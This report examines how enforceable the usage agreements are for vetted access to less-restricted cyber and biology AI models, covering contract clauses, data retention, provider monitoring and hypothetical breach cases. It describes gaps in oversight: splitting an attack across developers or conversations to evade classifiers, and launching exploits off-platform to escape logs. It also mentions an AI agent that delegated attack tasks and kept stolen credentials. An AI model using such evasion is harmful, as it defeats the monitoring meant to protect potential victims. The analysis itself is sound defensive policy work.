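# Enforceability of Usage Agreements for Vetted Access to Hazardous AI Capabilities

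## What is vetted access, and what is the contract for?

Vetted access is the release of an AI capability only to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer cybersecurity capabilities this way, and Anthropic runs a similar program for biology. A customer who passes the check gets a model that refuses fewer requests than the public one. In exchange, the customer accepts a *usage agreement*, which consists of the main contract, the developer's usage policy and any addendum for the program.

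Developers created these programs for *hazardous capabilities*, which are model abilities that could help cause serious harm. The standard example is finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Why developers hold capabilities back

Attackers and defenders ask a model for much the same things. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code." That request could come from a maintainer preparing a patch or an attacker planning a break-in. A filter that checks only the text of the request has to treat them alike, so it either refuses both or helps both. Vetting customers adds information that the prompt lacks about who is asking and for what purpose.

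On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix such flaws first.

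By June, Anthropic still had no safeguards it thought strong enough for general release, and it knew of no other developer that had them, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It also expected many rivals to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. If that forecast is right, restricting access can only give defenders a head start, not keep the capability secret for good. This matters for judging the contracts, because terms that only delay misuse by a year would still be useful.

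The developers have since changed what they withhold. Anthropic described Mythos 5, the successor for vetted customers, as the same underlying model as its public Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the current versions, also share one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. So vetted customers mostly get permission to use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

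OpenAI's own measurements support this. The company tested how often its models would complete requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login, and reported the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and the same model in the lower vetted tier completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant trained for the higher tier, completed 95.0%. The variant differs mainly in refusing less. It is better at some tasks, but the general model did best on a hard exploit-writing benchmark with a limit of 300 turns. If these figures are representative, the lower tier adds little for this kind of work, and the contract matters mostly in the upper tier.

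### The programs and who may join them

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026. In April it planned to expand the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI began using the Daybreak name in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). For a while it called Trusted Access the "governance model" for Daybreak, but it later treated the two as one program.

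The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August 10. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized Daybreak access, training, support and partnerships for defenders of essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

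Anthropic ran two programs at the same time for six months. Project Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations, based in over 15 countries. The original Cyber Verification Program reduced safeguards for security teams using Claude Opus and Sonnet, which are outside the Mythos class. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced both programs with a single three-tier program, announced in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

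Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). These findings help defenders, but attackers could exploit each flaw until someone patches it. An approved customer may therefore hold a stock of dangerous results as well as a permissive model.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated October 6, and OpenAI's undated help page set out the following tiers.

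| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations only, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
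| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organizations | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access. Using GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable cyber model, requires another approval on top of Red, and OpenAI warns that a purchase or commercial agreement alone does not guarantee any of this access. Biologists apply to Anthropic through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for cyber work does not remove the biology safeguards.

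### Four layers between a customer and misuse

OpenAI controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. Anthropic's program uses much the same controls. These controls fall into four layers: screening, technical safeguards, monitoring and contract. A hypothetical case shows where each layer fails.

Suppose a penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, applies for Red Team Access. Under the October rules, it must show one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. It must also attest to a list of security controls, including background checks and devices it controls. Because it works for clients, it needs a second approval for external use, normally as a "managed service" in which the firm's staff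 operate the model and clients see only finished reports. Anthropic approves both applications. Some months later, one of the firm's testers, who has a grudge against a former employer, uses the firm's access to break into that company's payroll system without anyone's permission.

*Screening* worked as designed here but did not help. The firm accurately described its record and the tester's past, but the grudge came later. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, which states that the identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

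*Technical safeguards* are the model's trained refusals and its classifiers, which are automated filters that screen requests and can block them. Anthropic bans some activity in every tier, including mass data destruction, extortion and any request with stated malicious intent. The tester states no intent. An exploit for a payroll server is a routine request at a firm like this one, and the model cannot check whether a signed letter of authorization exists.

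A developer can reduce the problem by not giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behavior comes with direct access. A user who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to abuse. That is presumably why the firm's clients may see reports but may not prompt the model. The testers, though, need direct access to do their jobs.

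*Monitoring* has a better chance. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, and its cyber program normally requires human review of automated flags. A reviewer might notice a suspicious target, but would need to know who the firm's clients are. And if the tester copies a working exploit to another machine and launches it from there, the attack never appears in the developer's logs.

The *contract* does three things that the other layers cannot. The first is to define permitted use. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy covers dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Under wording like that, a command that is allowed against a client's server is a breach when run against a former employer's. Software has trouble telling the two apart because the difference depends on a document in the firm's files.

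The contract also assigns responsibility. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for keeping use within the approved scope, so under such terms a firm could not easily dismiss the attack as one employee's private conduct.

The contract also creates legal claims. Criminal law generally forbids the break-in regardless of the agreement, and a developer can switch off an account without suing. But without a contract, the developer would have no promise to sue on, and if the contract is badly written, the firm might complain that switching off the account breached it. Anthropic guards against that complaint by reserving the right to withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

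### The vocabulary of the contract

The firm's statement that it runs background checks is an *attestation*, a signed statement that certain facts are true. If the agreement also makes it a *representation and warranty*, the developer has a remedy whenever the statement is false. For example, if the firm never checked the tester, the developer could base its claim on the false statement without having to prove who carried out the attack.

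The developer might discover the missing check by using an *audit right*, which is a contractual right to inspect the other party's records, systems or premises. It would most want this right when the customer has *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and outputs. The customer may then hold the only evidence.

Once the developer learns of the attack, it will ask whether the attack is a *material breach*, one serious enough to let the other party end the contract. Breaking into a stranger's payroll system very probably qualifies, while replacing an access key a day late probably doesn't. The developer may also seek an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something, such as an order that the firm stop using the exploit and delete its copies.

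Money is a more awkward remedy because most of the loss falls on the former employer rather than the developer. Some contracts address this with *liquidated damages*, a sum fixed in advance as payable on breach, so the developer doesn't have to prove what the breach cost. If the former employer sues the developer, an *indemnity* would oblige the firm to cover the developer's losses from that claim. A *liability cap* limits how much one party can recover from the other, and it may reduce the indemnity to a fraction of those losses unless the contract exempts it. Even an uncapped promise is worth little if the firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court might award.

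The former employer, as the victim, usually cannot sue on the firm's broken promise to Anthropic, because under the rule of *privity* a contract normally binds and benefits only its parties. It needs some other legal ground. Privity also limits enforcement down the supply chain, which a *flow-down clause* addresses by requiring a customer or reseller to impose the same terms on those it supplies.

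*Copyright preemption* can also defeat a claim between the parties themselves. Under this US rule, federal copyright law displaces some state-law claims, including some contract claims. It is more likely to block enforcement of a term about copying a model's outputs than one about breaking into payroll systems.

### Two senses of "enforceable"

These agreements can be "enforceable" in two senses. Lawyers usually mean that a court would uphold a clause, while a security team is more likely to mean that the developer could in practice detect a breach and make the remedy effective. The same clause can be enforceable in one sense but not the other.

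Even if the indemnity is valid, the firm may be unable to pay it. If the firm has six employees and a rented office, and the former employer lost several million dollars, the developer will win in court but collect almost nothing unless an insurer pays. If instead the firm works under zero data retention and the former employer never traces the intrusion, the developer won't know that it has a valid claim.

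A term can also have practical force even if a court might not uphold it. Anthropic can withdraw the firm's access in an afternoon, which would immediately disrupt a firm that has built its testing around the model. A judge might later decide that Anthropic used its discretion improperly, but that would come too late for a firm with client deadlines the same week. Similarly, some courts would refuse to award the sum in a liquidated-damages clause if they saw it as a punishment, but a nervous firm may pay before anyone asks a court.

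All of these remedies are against the firm. The tester may well have signed nothing with Anthropic personally. The agreement affects the tester mainly through which machines the firm lets staff use, whether it reads its logs, and how quickly it notices a target that no client asked it to test.

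## What do approved customers promise?

The penetration-testing firm in the payroll example had to accept specific terms before it could use a less restricted model, and any later claim against the firm depends on the wording of those terms. The fullest public example of such terms is the Participant Addendum that OpenAI attached to its application form for cyber customers. The addendum is undated, but it was on the form in August 2026.

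### OpenAI's cyber addendum

Applicants tell OpenAI who they are, who their contact person is, what relationship they already have with it, and how they intend to use the model. The addendum makes those answers part of the contract, so if a firm writes that it will test only its own payment system, that statement is as much a part of the agreement as the printed clauses.

In Clause 1, the company represents and warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects", with no exception for honest mistakes. The person who signs the form makes a weaker promise, attesting that the answers are accurate and complete to the best of that person's knowledge after due inquiry. If a manager checks with the company's lawyers but still enters the wrong legal entity after a merger, the attestation is true because the manager was careful and believed the answer, but the warranty is false and the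 company has breached the contract. The signer also attests to having authority to sign and all the internal approvals the company needs, which makes it harder for the company to disown the form later.

Customers must also report changes to their answers, but the addendum is unclear about which changes count. One sentence requires notice of "material changes". The next makes any failure to report in writing that any answer has changed a material breach of both the addendum and the main agreement. Read literally, the second sentence gives OpenAI grounds to end the whole relationship if a firm appoints a new contact person and forgets to report it. The firm could reply that the two sentences should be read together and that trivial changes don't count. The firm has to report a real change of business, such as starting to test systems for outside clients, on either reading.

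Clause 2 defines the approved use cases. OpenAI grants access for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only to the customer's own personnel. "Defensive" has to be read broadly, since the clause is also meant to enable real-world security testing, which involves attacking systems. The exclusion of uses that "may cause harm, disruption, or unauthorized access" is harder to reconcile with such testing, because ordinary penetration tests sometimes crash a server. If "may" covers every foreseeable accident, the exclusion rules out much of what the clause otherwise approves. A sensible reader would limit it to uses that are likely or intended to do harm, but the text doesn't contain that limit. Customers must also follow OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, which apply to all users. The 2025 text bans the destruction, compromise or breach of another's system or property.

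Clause 3 defines *cyber abuse* with a list that includes unauthorized access, exploitation, credential theft, malware, social engineering, evasion, lateral movement and denial-of-service attacks. Several of these are everyday work for a penetration tester. Lateral movement, for example, means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network, and clients pay testers to try it. The clause then exempts benign activities such as incident response, research and authorized security testing. The exemption does not apply if the activity enables real-world harm, targets live systems without authorization, or gives actionable help to abusers. So a fake phishing email that a bank sends to its own staff counts as social engineering, but it is exempt as authorized testing as long as nobody uses it on outsiders.

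Clause 4 covers approved access credentials, which are the organization ID, user IDs and API keys that OpenAI has approved. (An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software call the model.) The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need for it. The customer may not share the credentials with outsiders, or sell outsiders access to the capabilities, without OpenAI's prior written consent. The customer is responsible for all activity under the credentials. Read literally, this includes activity by someone who has stolen a key.

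The same clause requires a customer to notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorized use of the credentials, including use for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI's (2026) ordinary services agreement for US government buyers requires only that the customer report unauthorized access "promptly" once it knows of it. The addendum's duty applies on suspicion and covers misuse by the customer's own staff, so a firm that suspects one of its testers has to report that tester. The weakness is that the firm may lose its access by doing so.

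The last two clauses mostly concern remedies. Clause 5 reserves OpenAI's powers to act against a customer, and clause 6 is an indemnity. But clause 5 also lets OpenAI make continued access conditional on new requirements or documents, so customers may have to promise more after signing.

### Changes since August

The addendum did not change immediately when the Daybreak tiers launched. OpenAI's Japanese version of the form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, still had the same six clauses in late August. The company has since retitled the form *Request Daybreak Access*. The changes visible on OpenAI's public pages mostly concern how customers set up their accounts.

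In June, under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, customers were supposed to reserve an organization or workspace for internal security work. By the end of November, OpenAI allowed a company to keep customer-facing traffic in the same organization if it enabled Daybreak only for internal projects and users. Other conditions became stricter. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company goes through business verification and must enforce single sign-on wherever it uses Daybreak Red. By default, it can reach GPT-6 Cyber through the API only from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI also gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to register a physical security key. OpenAI can check most of these conditions through its own systems, so it has less need for a signed statement about them.

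The help pages also contain a second, shorter version of the Cyber Abuse Policy, which defines abuse as compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Its wording on exceeding a granted authorization has no counterpart in clause 3. This version was already on the June page, so both definitions were public in August. A customer that has promised to follow "OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy" could fairly ask which version that means. The addendum is the safer answer, because the customer accepted that text when it applied. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, bind API customers to the documentation on its developer platform, but the help center is a separate site.

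For penetration-testing firms, a bigger uncertainty is whether they can use Daybreak for clients at all. OpenAI permits work on systems the customer doesn't own if it has explicit authorization, but the onboarding guide limits use to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". A paid test of a client's network is both explicitly authorized and an external service. Perhaps OpenAI means only that clients must not reach the model through the firm, but the exclusion as written is broader. Firms that want to deliver cyber services can register through OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner*, but it is for a future phase of a partner program and doesn't guarantee access. A testing firm would be wise to get written confirmation before its first client job.

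### Anthropic's tiers and attestations

Anthropic requires more statements about the customer's own security, and each tier adds to the list. For Defense Access, an organization attests that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, this tier will require phishing-resistant authentication and ban static or long-lived keys. Red Team applicants already attest to phishing-resistant authentication, along with company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

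Anthropic can check some of this itself. Its Console, the dashboard where companies manage API access, keeps a Red Team or Specialized workspace inactive until an administrator turns API keys off. The Console also counts users, including every administrator. If an organization exceeds its limit of 75 or 25, all its workspaces lose program access until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic has to take the customer's word for background checks. The help page sets no standard for them, so unless the program terms do, a firm that ran a cheap search of criminal records could attest as honestly as one that interviewed each tester's former employers.

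The two upper tiers also restrict who may use the model. An organization may add only members of the team it named in its application, and each must meet the tier's security requirements.

The evidence Red Team applicants must supply depends on the type of team. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Testing firms instead show evidence of their standing in the industry. A smaller firm without an accreditation or similar proof can use a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The list for testing firms does not include the confirmation of advance approval, which is odd, since they are the applicants most likely to attack other people's systems.

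Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to every customer in every tier, so testing firms still may not discover or exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization. Its exception for security research covers systems the user owns or operates, systems whose owner has authorized the work, and bug bounty programs, in which companies invite outsiders to report flaws.

Anthropic also bans denial-of-service attacks, physical-world damage and election interference in every tier. Its list of banned acts has no exception for consent. Suppose a bank wants its red team to test the bank's own servers by flooding them with traffic. The Usage Policy's research exception seems to allow this, but the program's list forbids it. The bank should probably assume that the list takes precedence because it is more specific. OpenAI's clause 3 probably allows the same test, since it exempts authorized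 testing from its whole list of abuses.

Anthropic's rules on client work are clearer than OpenAI's. Ordinary approval covers a customer's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as its independent bug bounty research. Each service for clients needs separate approval and sign-off from a named company officer, and the customer must also accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and for "constrained products", defensive tools whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model. Serving clients without approval violates the program terms and is grounds for removal.

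### Terms that Anthropic shows to applicants

Anthropic's help page describes these rules, but it is not the text that customers accept. Section G of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement the main commercial contract, lets Anthropic offer trusted access and verification programs. Anthropic will show the customer any additional program terms before access, and the customer must accept them to take part. Anthropic may suspend or end a program, or one customer's access to it, with whatever notice the program terms specify.

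Section G lets the contract include rules that applicants see in the Verification Portal, the website where they apply. It contains no rules of its own about exploits, devices or clients. Applicants accept the terms in the portal before submitting their application, and they can download a copy of both. Other documents may also apply. For example, a customer that reaches Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must also accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum there.

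Lawyers often build contracts in layers like this, which lets Anthropic change a program without rewriting its main agreement. The *Service Specific Terms* override the main agreement where the two conflict, but Section G has no rule for a conflict between program terms and anything else, so the bank with the stress test can't tell from that section which terms would apply. The layers also affect people outside the contract. An insurer or a victim who wants to know what the payroll firm promised needs the firm's downloaded copy, because the help page is only a summary and Anthropic can edit it at any time.

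### Biology

In biology, the developers depend more on institutions to supervise their own people. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form for its mainline models, has an addendum much like the cyber one, with the same warranty of accurate answers and the same wording about material breach.

Permitted uses are narrower for biology customers than for cyber customers. A biology customer may do only the institutionally authorized research described in its approved application. A lab that applies for vaccine design and then moves to soil bacteria has left its approved use, even if the new work is harmless. A cyber customer that moves from malware analysis to patch review stays within its approved use because the cyber addendum defines that use in general terms, but the customer may have to report the change.

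Biology applicants then tick boxes for additional warranties. They can warrant that they have misconduct policies with reporting channels, and insider-risk controls such as periodic access reviews and, "where appropriate", background checks. They can also warrant that a named person watches for insider threats and oversees use of the program. OpenAI asks applicants to check all that apply, so each customer presumably warrants only what it has ticked. An institution with weak controls could leave a box empty without breaching anything, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to admit it.

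The biology terms require the customer to report any suspected or actual misuse within 24 hours. This is easier to apply than the cyber addendum's "immediately", which sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI may change the biology terms by posting an update on the form's web page, and a customer that keeps using the program accepts the change. The cyber addendum has no such clause.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences research, has a separate application. OpenAI's *Request access* lists the criteria for choosing applicants, which include misconduct reporting, insider-risk controls, a person accountable for safety, and access only for people with a defined and approved need. The binding promises are in separate service terms for the research beta, which an institution accepts after OpenAI approves it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organizations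 need an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply, and only approved users may use the model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route, for selected institutions that already have service agreements. OpenAI also looks at their biosafety and security controls before it grants access.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic described working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life sciences research and said it had enrolled its first participants. Section G covers verification programs in general, so these participants should also see any extra terms before they get access.

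Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* sets the outer limit on their work. It bans modifying, designing or testing biological agents to optimize their lethality, transmissibility or resistance to medical countermeasures. The policy has an exception for security research, but no similar one in its section on weapons. Scientists who modify viruses to kill tumor cells might reasonably ask whether this counts as optimizing a biological agent's lethality. The heading about weapons suggests that Anthropic doesn't mean to include them, but a sentence in the program terms could settle the question.

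The table compares the three programs with the most detailed public rules.

| Promise | OpenAI, cyber | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Warranty that all answers are true; duty to report changes | Attested security controls, with evidence for the upper tiers | Warranty that all answers are true; duty to report changes |
| Permitted work | Legitimate, defensive, authorized security work | Security work within the approved tier | Research described in the approved application |
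| Prohibited work | Cyber abuse, with an exemption for authorized testing | Usage Policy violations, plus acts banned in every tier | Anything outside the approved research |
| Security | Single sign-on for Red; listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Attestations that increase by tier, with background checks from Red Team up | Ticked warranties on misconduct reporting and insider risk |
| Client work | Outside Daybreak's internal-only rule, at least on a strict reading | Separate approval for each service | Only if the approved application describes it |
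| Reporting misuse | Immediately, on reasonable suspicion | No duty on the help page | Within 24 hours, on suspicion |

### The wording applied to three cases

The payroll break-in clearly breaches either company's terms. Clause 3 of the OpenAI addendum bans using the service to "facilitate" cyber abuse, which covers writing the exploit even though the tester launched it from another machine. The exemption for testing doesn't apply because nobody authorized the attack. The firm is responsible for the exploit because the tester wrote it with approved credentials. If the firm's security manager notices the attack in the logs and waits a week before telling OpenAI, the delay is a second breach. Anthropic would rely on the ban on unauthorized access in its *Usage Policy*. A claim based on the firm's attestations would be harder to make if they were true when the firm made them.

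A test that goes beyond what the client authorized is harder to judge. Suppose a hospital hires the firm to test its patient portal and signs a letter listing the four servers it may test. On one of them, a tester finds a password that also opens a billing database, which the letter doesn't mention. The tester logs in, sees patient records, takes one screenshot as proof and stops.

The firm would argue that this was authorized security testing, which clause 3 exempts, and that an attacker would also follow a stray password. OpenAI would reply that the exemption ends when a tester targets a live system without authorization, and the letter listed only four systems. The definition on OpenAI's help page suits OpenAI better. It covers testers who exceed their authorization, even without malicious intent, which it lists as only one of several ways to commit abuse. Looking at the records probably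 counts as compromising their confidentiality. But the firm can say it never signed the help page.

The answer may also depend on who owns the database. If an outside billing company owns it, the *Usage Policy* gives Anthropic a fairly strong case, because the system owner has to authorize the test and the hospital can't do that for another company's system. If the hospital owns it, the dispute is about what the letter allows. Some clients let testers move into connected systems and others forbid it, so the developer would need to read the letter and perhaps ask the hospital what it meant. If the hospital said afterwards that it didn't mind, that would not help an in-house red team, which has to confirm to Anthropic that each test has approval in advance. The rule on timing is less explicit for an outside firm.

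It isn't even clear that the firm has to report the incident to OpenAI. Clause 4 covers unauthorized use of credentials and use for an unapproved purpose, but here an approved user with a testing purpose reached the wrong target. OpenAI has the better argument, since an approved use has to be authorized, but a firm that didn't report the incident could have acted in good faith. The firm would be in much the same position if an AI agent had logged in instead of the tester, because the customer is responsible for all activity under its credentials, and the OpenAI *Service terms* make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do on their behalf.

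The wording doesn't cover some harmful conduct. Suppose the firm studies a popular file-transfer product on its own lab machine, and the model finds an unknown flaw and writes a working exploit. The firm is busy, so it doesn't tell the vendor and leaves the exploit on a shared drive for months. A thief then copies the exploit and uses it against hundreds of companies.

The research itself was allowed, and nobody misused the firm's account. The OpenAI addendum allows responsible disclosure but doesn't require it, and it doesn't require customers to store exploits securely or delete them when access ends. The OpenAI *Service terms*, by contrast, require a customer to delete any software licensed from OpenAI when the license ends. OpenAI could base a claim on the exclusion of uses that "may cause harm", but the claim looks weak because clause 2 exists to permit vulnerability research such as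 writing an exploit in a lab.

Anthropic also treats coordinated disclosure as permitted work, and its help page sets no deadline for telling a vendor about a flaw. The controls that firms attest to on devices and outbound traffic would make the theft harder. But these controls cover a firm's general security, and a firm could keep all of them in place and still leave an exploit where too many people can reach it. The program terms may require more.

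OpenAI would have a better claim if the firm had sold the exploit to a broker. Such a sale is hard to call defensive, and it might count as actionable help to abusers, depending on the broker's customers. The ban on selling access to the capabilities would fit less well, because buying an exploit the model produced doesn't let the buyer use the model.

Approved customers find so many flaws that they probably store exploits carelessly or fail to tell the vendor about a flaw more often than they sell what they find. A developer could fill most of this gap in its agreement with a short clause that sets a deadline for reporting flaws to the vendor and requires customers to encrypt exploits and delete them when the work is done.

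## How would a developer find out about a breach?

A deadline for reporting flaws to vendors, like every other promise in these agreements, would do little unless the developer could find out that a customer had broken it. A developer can search its own logs of what customers asked the model, require customers to answer questions, or inspect their records and systems. The published terms provide for a lot of logging and some questioning, but no inspection.

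### The developer's own logs

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of all API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect others. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. If a company has zero data retention, OpenAI can still screen each of its requests on arrival but can't read them later.

Screening requests one at a time misses some attacks. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) quoted an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Each question is ordinary, but together they could begin an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026)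 described a real operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Anthropic responded by changing its contract. Section F of its *Service Specific Terms* lets it designate some models as "Covered Models". A customer who uses one agrees that Anthropic may retain and review inputs and outputs, even if Anthropic had earlier promised that customer zero data retention. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, with a retention period of 30 days. By December 4 it covered every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If a customer leaves retention switched off, the API rejects its requests to these models.

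Suppose the tester in the payroll case asks Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic stores the prompt and the answer, and its automated systems analyze them along with other traffic. If the systems flag nothing, no employee can read the conversation, and Anthropic deletes it after 30 days. If they flag it, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records the access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes these steps and says Anthropic may keep flagged data longer. So if the former employer reports the break-in to Anthropic seven weeks later, the conversation will probably be gone unless the systems flagged it.

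Anthropic's cyber program has its own rule requiring data retention for everyone enrolled, which also covers Opus and Sonnet. However, an organization with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the program's models with zero data retention for internal work. The payroll firm tests other companies' systems, so it would have to leave retention on for that work.

### Logs held by cloud companies

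Customers can also reach these models through a cloud company, which may hold the logs instead of the developer. On Google Cloud, customers must first accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on July 30, 2026. By accepting it, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. Google may review them with automated tools and, where necessary, have authorized staff read them, but only to ensure safe and compliant use. This includes detecting breaches of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions", which helps developers because Google can look for breaches of the contract as well as obvious crimes.

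Some large customers have a Cloud Master Agreement instead of Google's standard online terms. Google exempts them from human review by default, but only when they use Google's own models.

| Models on Google Cloud | What Google may keep | Human review of master-agreement customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google models | Prompts under investigation, for up to 90 days | None by default, and no prompt logging |
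| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | None by default |
| Claude Mythos and Fable; GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Staff may assess flagged prompts |

The second row is the most worrying because Google's staff have no default right to read what its largest customers do with Argon (Cyber Permissive), a model that, judging by its name, has relaxed cyber safeguards. Google is stricter with its competitors' models, perhaps because the competitors insist on it. Anthropic, for example, requires customers on Google Cloud to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with it for abuse monitoring. A model provider can exempt a project from the addendum by approving zero data retention for it.

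In October, Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, did not support the human review of flags that Anthropic's cyber program normally requires. Anthropic therefore admitted only Bedrock customers that had a retention exemption. It planned to admit others once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the logs in the customer's own cloud account, was available. Pogorelec reported that this arrangement reached public beta in November with Bedrock support. Under it, nobody at Anthropic or Amazon can read a flagged conversation, so Bedrock customers can now qualify without provider review, even though the lack of that review had kept them out.

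### What logs can't show

Logs record that the model wrote an exploit, but not where the exploit went afterwards, so a developer could not detect the payroll break-in or the file-transfer theft from them. Even if the developer read all of either firm's traffic, it would find only research that the agreement allows. A careful wrongdoer could also split the job, asking one developer's model for the exploit and another's for help avoiding detection, so that neither developer sees the whole plan.

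Logs also identify an account rather than a person, so if two testers share a login, the developer can't tell which of them asked for the exploit.

False alarms are also a problem, because approved customers' legitimate work routinely looks suspicious. As a hypothetical example, if one session in 10,000 is real misuse, and a classifier flags 90% of misuse and 5% of legitimate work, then out of 10,000 sessions it will flag about 500 legitimate ones and probably catch the bad one. A reviewer would have to read about 550 flagged conversations for each real case found. For a firm that specializes in writing exploits, the false alarm rate would probably be higher than 5%. Many of the flagged conversations would look much the same, since an exploit for a client's server looks like an exploit for anyone else's. The reviewer usually has to ask the customer to tell them apart.

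### Questions and inspections

Section D.2 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires any customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with the Usage Policy, including requests to verify the customer's identity and its use of the services. Anthropic could use this section to ask the payroll firm for the client's letter authorizing a particular test. If the firm refuses, it breaches D.2, and Anthropic may suspend its access.

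The clause refers to the Usage Policy, though, so it may not cover whether the firm ran background checks, which is a question about the program's rules. Anthropic would probably answer that D.2 covers the "use of the Services" generally, or rely on the terms that it shows applicants in its portal. A bigger weakness is that a customer can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, and section D isn't on the list of sections that survive termination. Anthropic could argue that section D survives anyway, because the agreement also preserves any provision that must survive to serve its essential purpose, but a firm that quit on receiving an awkward question could dispute that. Once the agreement has ended, Anthropic might have to start an arbitration to get documents.

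OpenAI has similar leverage because clause 5 of the cyber addendum lets it demand new documents. Its current application form also requires applicants to be willing to provide more information before and after they get access. This leverage depends on the firm still needing the model, so it doesn't work on a firm that already has the exploit it wanted.

Customers also have to report some problems themselves. Anthropic's commercial terms are narrower than OpenAI's duty to report suspected misuse, since they require only a prompt report if the customer believes its account has been compromised. That would cover a stolen password, but probably not an approved tester who uses an approved login to pursue a private grudge, unless the program terms require more.

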